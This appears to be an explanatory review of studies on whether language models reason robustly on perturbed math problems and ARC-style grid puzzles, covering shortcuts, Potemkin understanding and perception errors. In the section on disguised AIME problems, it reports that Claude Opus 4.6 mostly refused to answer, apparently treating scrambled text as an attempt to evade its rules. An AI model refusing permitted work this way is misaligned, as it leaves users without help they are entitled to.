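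Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, so at least some of the changes are probably real. The other 12 models may also have dropped by a few points, since 100 original questions are too few to rule that out.

For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats. These formats reworded the worked examples, listed the given quantities under headings or asked for a Python program. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely partly on familiar patterns, but they can't rule out that the models are just very sensitive to formatting. Llama 3 8B, for instance, often gave no answer when the format changed.

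### Did larger numbers make the variants harder?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K, but the one template they printed in full uses larger numbers. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The answer is 14 balls. The template sets the total between 100 and 500 and the answer between 85 and 200, so it can't produce the original question.

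Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two small models added numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. The estimates come from a single template, so they show only that arithmetic errors could explain much of the drop in some models.

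Długosz and colleagues then compared the numbers in all the questions and confirmed that those in the variants are larger. They measured size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so the total rises by one when a number is multiplied by ten. For example, 31, 8 and 9 give 3.3, while 80, 60 and 70 give 5.5. After they controlled for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

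Arithmetic errors don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, however. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution has four equations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for only 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop. Długosz and colleagues also found that larger numbers barely affected Gemma 2 9B, and the only explanation they could find for its drop was that it had learned patterns from its training data.

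Larger numbers may also cause errors other than arithmetic mistakes. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a benchmark that varies the size of the numbers across six levels. According to Długosz and colleagues, the benchmark showed that large numbers can lead a model to choose the wrong steps, so giving it a calculator doesn't always fix the errors.

A newer model shows a much smaller drop. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, each paired with its original. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and in 1.8% of the pairs it solved the original but not the changed version. Letting it write and run code did not make it more robust. Since GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates, those 18 or so failures could come from just a few of them.

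### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more when they added a statement that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

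| Model | Variants without the extra sentence | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them statistically significant for every model. Two of the models did no better when shown worked examples that also contained irrelevant sentences.

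Another criticism is that the sentences may have been relevant. People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write similar sentences for 945 questions. The models' accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

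The experimenters then used GPT-5.5 to check which sentences were truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One sentence that passed is about a worker taking three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later total. One that failed is about three of a basketball player's shots that "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes his score. On the questions whose added sentences passed, accuracy dropped by between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

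The GPT-4o version was from 2024, so its better result must come from the choice of sentences, not from progress in the models. This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, but the check is not decisive. With 117 questions, it could miss a drop of a few points. The auditor was also a language model, and it may have rejected the very sentences that tend to mislead language models. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the audit, it disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many sentences, although the drops on the questions it accepted were not significant either. Human auditors would provide a more independent check.

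Ambiguity also can't explain every error in the original study. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The word "now" makes it hard to read the question as asking for the lower price, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

### Disguised competition problems

Grade-school problems are too easy to show much about today's strongest models. In 2026, researchers tested eight models on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. They disguised the text of the problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For all but one simple disguise, the prompt explained how the text had been altered, and the model had to undo the change before solving the problem.

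| Change | What happens to the text | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentences | The last sentence comes first | Very little |
| New terms | A list of definitions inside the problem gives some terms new meanings | Remembering the definitions |
| Mixed problems | Two problems alternate by line, word or character, and only the first needs solving | Separating the two, which is hardest by character |
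| Snake | The text winds back and forth through a grid, along the rows or the columns | Following the path |
| Rail fence | The characters zigzag across several rows | Rebuilding the text one character at a time |

Only the first of these comes close to changing just the format. The others add a decoding task, and one decoding mistake can change a number and make an otherwise correct solution give the wrong answer.

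The leading commercial models kept most of their accuracy. Over the 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54%, with average losses of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. All the models did fairly well when terms were changed, but the open-weight models did poorly when words were broken into separate characters. Qwen3-30B solved none of the mixed problems that alternated by character.

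Comparing the two snake versions suggests how much of the loss in accuracy came from decoding the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran along the rows and 65% when it ran down and up the columns. Both versions use the same mathematics, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the grid. Half the rows in the first version read normally from left to right, which probably made it easier. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns.

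Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

Some open-weight models got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. When the problem text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens per problem and got every one wrong. When open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters had to solve several undisguised problems in a single response, they also became less accurate on the later ones. This suggests that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning. Decoding a disguised problem may have the same effect by adding text to the response before the mathematics begins.

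### Training on abstract versions of problems

If models tie a solution too closely to particular numbers, training them to reason with symbols might help. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, tried this with small open-weight models. Their method solves a problem like the one about Li and Jung in four steps:

1. A larger language model replaces the numbers 12 and 2 with the symbols in0 and in1.
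2. The trained model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes a solution in symbols, here out0 = in0 + in1.
3. A simple program extracts the equations from the solution.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the answer, 14.

Gao and colleagues first trained the models on example solutions in this form, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. A model received the first if its equations led to the right answer. The second was larger the closer its equations were to the reference equations, so a partly correct solution still received some credit.

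They tested the models on GSM-Plus, which contains one variant of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions for every type of change. In the table, "ordinary" means the model saw eight worked examples and reasoned in words, without the new training.

| Model and method | Original | New numbers | Rephrased | Irrelevant condition added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary | 42.4% | 34.8% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
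| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary | 91.8% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 82.3% |

Rephrasing the questions made little difference with either method. New numbers lowered the larger model's score by 7.7 points with the ordinary method and by almost nothing with AbstRaL, although the model scored 2.6 points lower on the original questions with AbstRaL. Reinforcement learning on ordinary solutions raised the larger model's score on the original questions to 93.4%, but new numbers still lowered it by 7.4 points.

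The result for new numbers is less impressive than it looks, because symbols replace the numbers before the trained model sees the question. Changing 16 to 20 therefore usually leaves the model's input the same. The separate solver also prevents arithmetic mistakes. To check how much these tools contributed, Gao and colleagues had the trained model do all four steps itself. The larger model then scored 88.9% on the original questions and 88.6% with new numbers, so it could remove the numbers and put them back almost as reliably as the tools.

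The improvement on irrelevant conditions is more informative, because replacing numbers with symbols does not remove the distracting text. The larger model's drop shrank from 15.5 points to 6.9. Most of this improvement came from teaching it to list the smaller questions first and quote the facts needed for each. Without that part of the training, its score with irrelevant conditions fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, while its score with new numbers hardly changed. Robustness to new numbers and to distractions therefore seem to depend on different skills, at least in this model.

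### Changing the mathematics itself

Some changes look small but turn a problem into a different one. Mirzadeh and colleagues made such changes on purpose by adding conditions to their templates. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, so the hour costs $18.

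Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% on the standard variants to 68.1% with one extra condition and 41.8% with two. GPT-4o scored 94.9%, 93.9% and 88.0% on the same three sets, while o1-preview stayed above 92% on all of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the accelerating drops as a sign of pattern matching. But each condition adds steps, so even a model that reasons well has more chances to make a mistake, as it does with a larger ARC grid. These results measure how well models handle longer problems rather than how robust they are to new numbers.

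*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests whether models rely on shortcuts by changing the method a problem requires. It takes the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and makes two altered versions of each. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original. The hard version has similar wording but needs a different, harder method.

In an invented example, a problem asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which are 2 and 3. A solver can get the answer, 5, without finding the solutions, by flipping the sign of the −5 in front of x. In a simple variant, x² − 7x + 10 = 0, the same trick correctly gives 7. In a hard variant, |x|² − 5|x| + 6 = 0, the solutions are 2, −2, 3 and −3, so their sum is 0, but a model that has learned only the trick would still answer 5. Changing only the numbers would never reveal this, because the trick works for every equation of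 the original kind. A model could also fail the hard variant because it can't use the new method, so failure doesn't prove that it relied on the trick.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Frieday, Blank and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that would apply this kind of testing to frontier reasoning models on olympiad problems. The organizers plan to supply newly published problems in symbolic form, so that programs can generate variants. They also plan to supply measurements of how robustly each model solves the problems. Contestants would try to tell from a model's internal workings whether it solves problems robustly.

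## Does a correct answer show that the model found the intended rule?

An experimenter can ask a model to state its rule along with its answer, instead of examining its internal workings. Beger and colleagues did this on ConceptARC in their study of performance and competence. Performance is the score, and competence is the general ability the score is meant to measure. A model can score well without that ability if it relies on shortcuts, which are patterns that fit the demonstrations but are not the intended rule.

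In one ConceptARC task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule: find the colours that occur least often, sort their digits and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. On the row 2 5 7, it would correctly give 5. On the row 5 2 7, it would still give 5, but the middle colour is 2. A model that uses a shortcut like this can get full marks on a benchmark and then fail when two cells are swapped.

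### Grids and rules on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) one attempt at each of the 480 test inputs. Each time, the model had to return an output grid and a rule in plain words. The researchers varied whether the models saw text or images and whether they could run Python code, and they tested o3 at low and medium reasoning effort. For comparison, they used unpublished data from the original study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

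With text input, medium reasoning effort and no code, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People got 73.0%. Claude's score would rise to 72.5% if answers in the wrong format counted. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports a human accuracy of 91% on the same benchmark. The 73% counts only first attempts, which probably explains the difference.

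ConceptARC's designers argued that high accuracy across many variations of a concept indicates a robust understanding of it. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the rule the designers intended and sorted the stated rules into three classes. The task "remove the top and bottom objects" produced an example of each class.

- **Intended:** Claude removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
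- **Unintended:** Gemini sorted the objects by their number of cells, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two. This fitted every demonstration, although the digits have nothing to do with top and bottom. It gave the wrong grid for the test input.
- **Incorrect:** o3 removed all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every demonstration.

Sorting the rules took some judgement. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four team members independently judged the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70.

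A model might also solve a puzzle one way and describe another. The researchers found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. This makes the stated rule a reasonable guide to what the model did, though it doesn't prove that the model followed it.

When o3 could run code, it got 75.6% of the grids right, and about 27% of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Without code, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, and 32% of those came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

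The human figure is less certain than the others. Moskvichev and colleagues collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. It seems far more likely that they resembled the rest, which would make the share 9%.

People also never saw the digits, so they couldn't have sorted objects by colour code. Nobody has tested whether people who read the puzzles as text would use similar shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that others had cited high scores on the same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

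### How often does a shortcut work?

The published percentages also show how often models got the test grid right when they stated an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration. With text and code, o3 stated such a rule for about 137 of the 480 inputs and got the right grid for 76 of them, or 55%. The figure was 54% for Gemini and 36% for Claude.

When o3 stated the intended rule, it got 96% of the grids right. It did worse with shortcuts, partly by definition, because the intended rule always gives the right grid if the model applies it correctly. Shortcuts may also be more common on difficult tasks. Even so, a shortcut that explained every example o3 had seen worked only about half the time on the next one.

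Some shortcuts give correct answers on several test inputs. One task shows overlapping shapes, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. Covering part of a shape lowers its density, so this shortcut worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all three of the task's test inputs. It could fail if the shape on top were a hollow frame, which has a low density even when nothing covers it.

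In another task, only two answers were plausible, a line along the top or a line down the right side. A solver that noticed this could guess correctly about half the time without knowing the rule for choosing between them.

An unintended rule isn't always a mistake. The demonstrations rarely rule out every alternative, and Beger and colleagues don't count these rules as incorrect. In one task about inside and outside, Gemini erased a magenta cell if it touched black background that connected to the edge of the grid. Having a clear path to the edge is a sensible definition of being outside. The rule works as well as the intended one for thin shapes, but it checks cells one at a time, so it would leave the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta block because that cell touches no background.

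Other unintended rules may be just as robust as the intended ones. To extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a long procedure that removed the background and calculated the shortest repeating unit in each direction. Few people would describe the task that way, but the procedure isn't obviously more fragile than "find the shape that repeats". The only way to find out whether an unusual rule breaks is to test it on more grids.

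The models also didn't always use the same kind of rule when given the same input again. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test inputs three times. The share of each model's rules in each class stayed about the same, but only 54% to 56% of the inputs got a rule of the same class in all three runs. Across all its runs with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 inputs, so it could often find the intended rule, but not reliably.

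### The opposite result with images

When the models saw the puzzles as images, they got far fewer grids right, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The table covers the runs at medium effort with code.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
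| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When o3 found the intended rule for a task presented as images, it still produced a wrong grid about half the time. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so poor perception probably explains many of these errors. Scoring only the grids would therefore underestimate how often the models found the rule.

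When tasks were given as text, accuracy overestimated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude found the intended rule about as often as o3, although its accuracy was 20 points lower. It more often stated the right rule and then applied it wrongly or returned its answer in the wrong format. The number of correct grids is therefore a poor guide to which of these two models was better at finding the intended rules.

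Newer models score higher on ConceptARC. Mondorf and colleagues report 86.67% for Qwen3.5-27B and 25.56% for the older Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 23 points lower on their new tasks for the same concepts. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that some recent models had seen the original benchmark during training, though the new tasks may also be harder. Beger and colleagues have not judged the rules given by models newer than their original three.

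### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that a correct answer can be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. They start with how exams work for people, who misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. For example, a person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will keep making the same mistake, so a few questions are enough to reveal it.

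Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by holding f\*. A model has Potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

In other words, the model correctly answers every question that would prove a person understood the concept, but still misunderstands it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. On this argument, a human exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

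Similarly, a person who correctly removes the top and bottom objects in an ARC test input has almost certainly understood the rule, because few people would think of sorting the objects by colour code. Gemini did produce that sorting rule, so a correct grid from Gemini is weaker evidence that it found the intended one.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed on average 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

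The paper also reports a 55% failure rate for judging whether an example fits a concept. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples, and the researchers doubled that rate so that random guessing would count as 100%.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. It also criticizes the paper for lacking a human baseline and for rescaling its failure rates. The post halves all of those rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification figures in that table. The post's author still accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalize badly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

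The formal definition also does not allow for slips. A poet who knows exactly what a haiku is may miscount a syllable, and that one error would make f differ from f\*. To distinguish slips from misunderstanding, experimenters have to check whether the errors persist.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models contradicted themselves. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation whether what it had written fitted the concept. The paper reports rescaled scores, which convert to contradiction rates of 32% for GPT-4o and only about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models graded their own answers to new questions. Its grades were wrong 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

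### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin*, the benchmark on which five models wrote programs for ARC rules, is named after this idea. Beger and colleagues use it to test whether a model that infers a rule can also apply it in other ways. The table shows their five tests for the rule "remove the top and bottom objects".

| Use | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program for the rule | Code that removes the top and bottom objects from any suitable grid |
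| Classification | Judge whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which only the top object has gone |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw four objects, then a grid with only the middle two |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Delete the bottom object from an output that still contains it |
| Inversion | Work out an input that could have produced a given output | Add one object above the others and one below |

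The researchers ran each test twice on all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, always in a new conversation with the same demonstrations.

| Model | Output grid | All five uses | Difference | Product of the five accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 30.9 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 37.6 points | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 24.8 points | 20.1% |
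| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 50.0 points | 30.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 52.3 points | 8.1% |

The models rank differently when they have to pass all five tests. Kimi K2.5 produced the fewest correct output grids, but it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 by that measure.

Some of the difference is simple arithmetic, because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one. GPT-5.4 passed definition on 73.6% of tasks, classification on 83.8%, constrained generation on 77.2%, editing on 84.0% and inversion on 85.1%. If success in one use were unrelated to success in the others, it would pass all five on

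0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 34.0%

of tasks. If it always failed on the same tasks, it could pass all five on up to 73.6%, its lowest single accuracy. The actual figure was 46.6%, closer to the first case. GPT-5.4 had some tasks that it could handle in every way, but many of its failures were scattered across tasks that it otherwise handled well.

Strict scoring also lowers the figures. A model passes classification only if it judges all five pairs correctly, so a score of 83.8% corresponds to about 96.5% accuracy on single pairs, assuming independent errors. A program has to be right on about 300 grids, while inversion requires only one correct answer. So the scores don't show which use of a rule is hardest.

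### Is it misunderstanding or inconsistency?

Repeating a single test five times would also reveal failures. Beger and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-5.4 and 20 tasks where it had passed all five uses, leaving out tasks with trivial rules such as a single rotation. Testing each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing one use five times.

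The difference of about five points is statistically significant, but it shrinks to 0.6 points (15.0% against 14.4%) without constrained generation. Most of these failures seem to reflect general unreliability, which repeating one kind of test would also have revealed.

A single pass proves little, as the same 20 tasks show. In ten further rounds with different pairs and grids, GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the time but failed at least once on 15 of the tasks. If it had an independent 70% chance of passing each round, it would have passed all ten on about 3% of tasks. It did so on 25%, so it was consistent on a few tasks and erratic on the others. Some decline was inevitable, because any set of tasks that a model has just passed will include some that it passed by luck.

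The programs GPT-5.4 wrote for these tasks never failed, even on thousands of additional grids, so it had formulated the rules correctly. Its failures came from the other four uses.

Beger and colleagues looked for the same pattern in all five models by comparing each model's answers in another test with the output of its own programs. They kept only programs that worked on the task's original examples. These programs matched 99.1% of the models' correct answers but only 21.1% of their wrong ones. The researchers take this as direct evidence of a failure resembling Potemkin understanding, since the models gave answers that contradicted rules they had formulated correctly.

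A fully correct program would disagree with every wrong answer, giving 0% agreement, so the low figure of 21.1% is less surprising than it sounds. The error rates of models with a working program are more useful. Based on the published counts, these models misjudged 7% of the pairs in classification and failed 16% of the time in constrained generation and 10% in inversion. These errors are common enough to matter to anyone relying on the models, but in most cases a model that could write a working program could also use the rule in other ways.

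Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written. It had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. That would still be inconsistent, but it isn't the same as knowing a rule and being unable to apply it.

### New tasks in P-ARC

Developers have reported training o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. Beger and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which they estimate to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 got 87.6% of the output grids right on the public tasks and 64% on P-ARC, while GPT-5.4 fell from 84.2% to 31%. Claude passed all five uses on 8% of the new tasks, GPT-5.4 on 6%, and the other three models on 1% to 4%.

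The lower scores might reflect unfamiliar tasks, harder tasks or both. P-ARC has no formal human baseline that could separate these explanations. The researchers showed each task to colleagues who hadn't written it, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one solved it. They allowed several attempts and didn't record how long people took. They also didn't report how well people do on the five uses, so nobody knows what share of P-ARC tasks an average person would pass on all five.

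Few of the failures came from faulty code. About 85% of the failed programs on P-ARC ran but returned at least one wrong grid.

The classification results are harder to interpret because a model that called every pair invalid would pass 16% of the time on P-ARC. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 14%, so neither did clearly better. The models had the most trouble with invalid pairs based on mistakes that people had made or designed. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these as valid, compared with 3% of the pairs that combined an input with the output from a different example of the same task.

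Human mistakes may be hard to spot because they are subtle. But some may follow a different rule that also fits the demonstrations, in which case accepting them is reasonable. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the classification checks whether a model follows the benchmark's chosen rule, not whether other rules are possible.

### Would stronger models do better?

The researchers generally used low reasoning effort because each task required so many tests. More reasoning would probably raise the scores, since turning off Claude Opus 4.6's extended reasoning reduced the share of public tasks on which it passed all five uses from 37.6% to 21.8%. Developers have also released stronger models since then, so the PotARCin scores are best read as results for models from early 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort.

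A newer result suggests that the best models have become more dependable, at least at producing output grids. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on four instances of each of 50 private rules. The model averaged 95%, slightly above its 91% on public tasks. That average means it solved all four instances for at least about 80% of the rules.

These scores limit how much Claude Opus 5.5 could have relied on fragile shortcuts, though they don't show which rules it used. If its shortcuts had worked only 55% of the time, as o3's did on ConceptARC, it could have used them for at most about a ninth of its answers. The same limit doesn't apply to weaker models such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which averaged only 26.5% on the private rules.

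## When a model fails a changed task, is weak reasoning the cause?

GLM-5.3 Flash got almost three quarters of the private *Continual-ARC* puzzles wrong, but its score doesn't show why. To solve a grid puzzle, a model has to read the grid, infer the rule, apply it and write out the answer. A mistake at any step produces a wrong grid, and not every mistake is a failure of reasoning. Several experiments try to isolate one possible cause by removing it, for example by giving the model a description of each grid or the full procedure for solving the puzzle.

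### Did the model see the puzzle correctly?

People recognize the objects in a picture without effort, which may give them an advantage on ARC-style puzzles that has little to do with reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They point out that people find the same puzzle far harder as rows of digits than as a picture.

They split the test into two stages to separate perception from reasoning. First, a model describes in words the objects in each image and their shapes, colours and positions. It receives one image at a time, so it can't compare an input with its output or one demonstration with another. Then a model receives all the images and descriptions together, infers the rule and applies it.

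The experiment used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC has the same format as ARC but smaller grids. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings. The drawings in one group share a property that the other group lacks, and the solver has to say which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, certain objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what a new set of objects will do.

| Puzzles (weaker and stronger model) | Weaker model, images only | Weaker model describes and solves | Stronger model describes, weaker one solves | Stronger model, images only |
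|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.1% | 20.1% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, o1) | 8.1% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o, o1) | 62.0% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o) | 22.0% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93.0% |

Describing the images before solving the tasks raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points, even though the same model did both. Better descriptions helped more. With descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o solved almost as many Mini-ARC tasks as Claude did alone.

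One of the descriptions printed in the paper contains a perception error. In that puzzle, the position of a single yellow cell in a two-by-two block determines how far to rotate a green shape. The yellow cell is at the lower left of the block, but the description puts it at the upper right. A solver that relied on the description would probably miss the rule, however well it reasoned.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. Perception errors are mistakes in reading the demonstrations or the test input, while reasoning errors are mistakes in inferring or applying the rule.

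| Puzzles | Images only: perception errors | Images only: reasoning errors | With the model's own descriptions: perception errors | With the model's own descriptions: reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50 tasks) | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100 tasks) | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50 tasks) | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

When the models worked from images only, perception accounted for 103 of their 120 errors, or 86%. (The paper's summary gives about 80%.) Perfect vision might have fixed fewer of the failures than that, because the count includes only the earliest error in each. A model that misread the grid might also have failed to infer the rule from a correct reading, so the count may make reasoning look better than it is. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but the total fell by only seven because reasoning errors rose from five to 13. The ACRE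 results support the perception hypothesis more strongly. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, the perception errors disappeared and the total fell from 38 to nine.

The two stages may not completely separate seeing from reasoning. For Mini-ARC, the prompt also asked for "any additional patterns in the grid", and spotting a pattern is arguably part of reasoning. A stronger model could therefore pass on some of its reasoning in the description. Writing a description also gives a model more text to work through before it answers. Having the model reason at the same length without describing the images would show how much that extra text helps.

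The results for o1 don't fit the hypothesis well. On Mini-ARC, o1 working alone scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o did with o1's descriptions. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 was trained on Mini-ARC, since it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 there but did worse on ARC-AGI. But o1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, so better reasoning could also explain the gap.

These findings apply to models that work from images, so the 86% figure doesn't carry over to ARC Prize's leaderboard for grid puzzles, which uses text. The figure is consistent with o3's results with images on ConceptARC, where the model often found the right rule but drew the wrong grid. An experimenter who changes how a puzzle looks should therefore check that the model can still read it before blaming a failure on weak reasoning.

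### Could the model use the input it received?

Text also has to reach a model in a usable form. A language model's embedding layer is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which many later layers then process. Yun and colleagues froze those later layers in LLaMA2-7b, a small Meta model from 2023, and trained only the embedding layer on each kind of puzzle.

Before this training, the model did no better than chance on text versions of two puzzle sets, ACRE and RAVEN. It scored 26.4% on ACRE, where guessing would give 33.3%, and 12.9% on RAVEN, where guessing would give 12.5%. RAVEN is modelled on Raven's matrices. In a typical problem, every row contains a medium, a large and a huge shape, so a row with a medium and a huge hexagon needs a large one. After the training, the model solved both sets almost perfectly, about as well as when Yun and colleagues tuned all its layers.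 But on ARC, where the untuned model solved 1% of the tasks, its score stayed low after training. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the complexity and length of the tasks.

One reading is that the model could already do the reasoning and only needed the input in a different form. The frozen layers didn't change, so they must already have been able to carry out the necessary steps. Yun and colleagues compare the model to a database that accepts queries in only one language. If it rejects a query in another language, that doesn't show that it can't look things up.

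Alternatively, the training may have supplied the ability. It used many examples with the right answers, from which the embedding layer may have learned part of the task as well as the format. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too.

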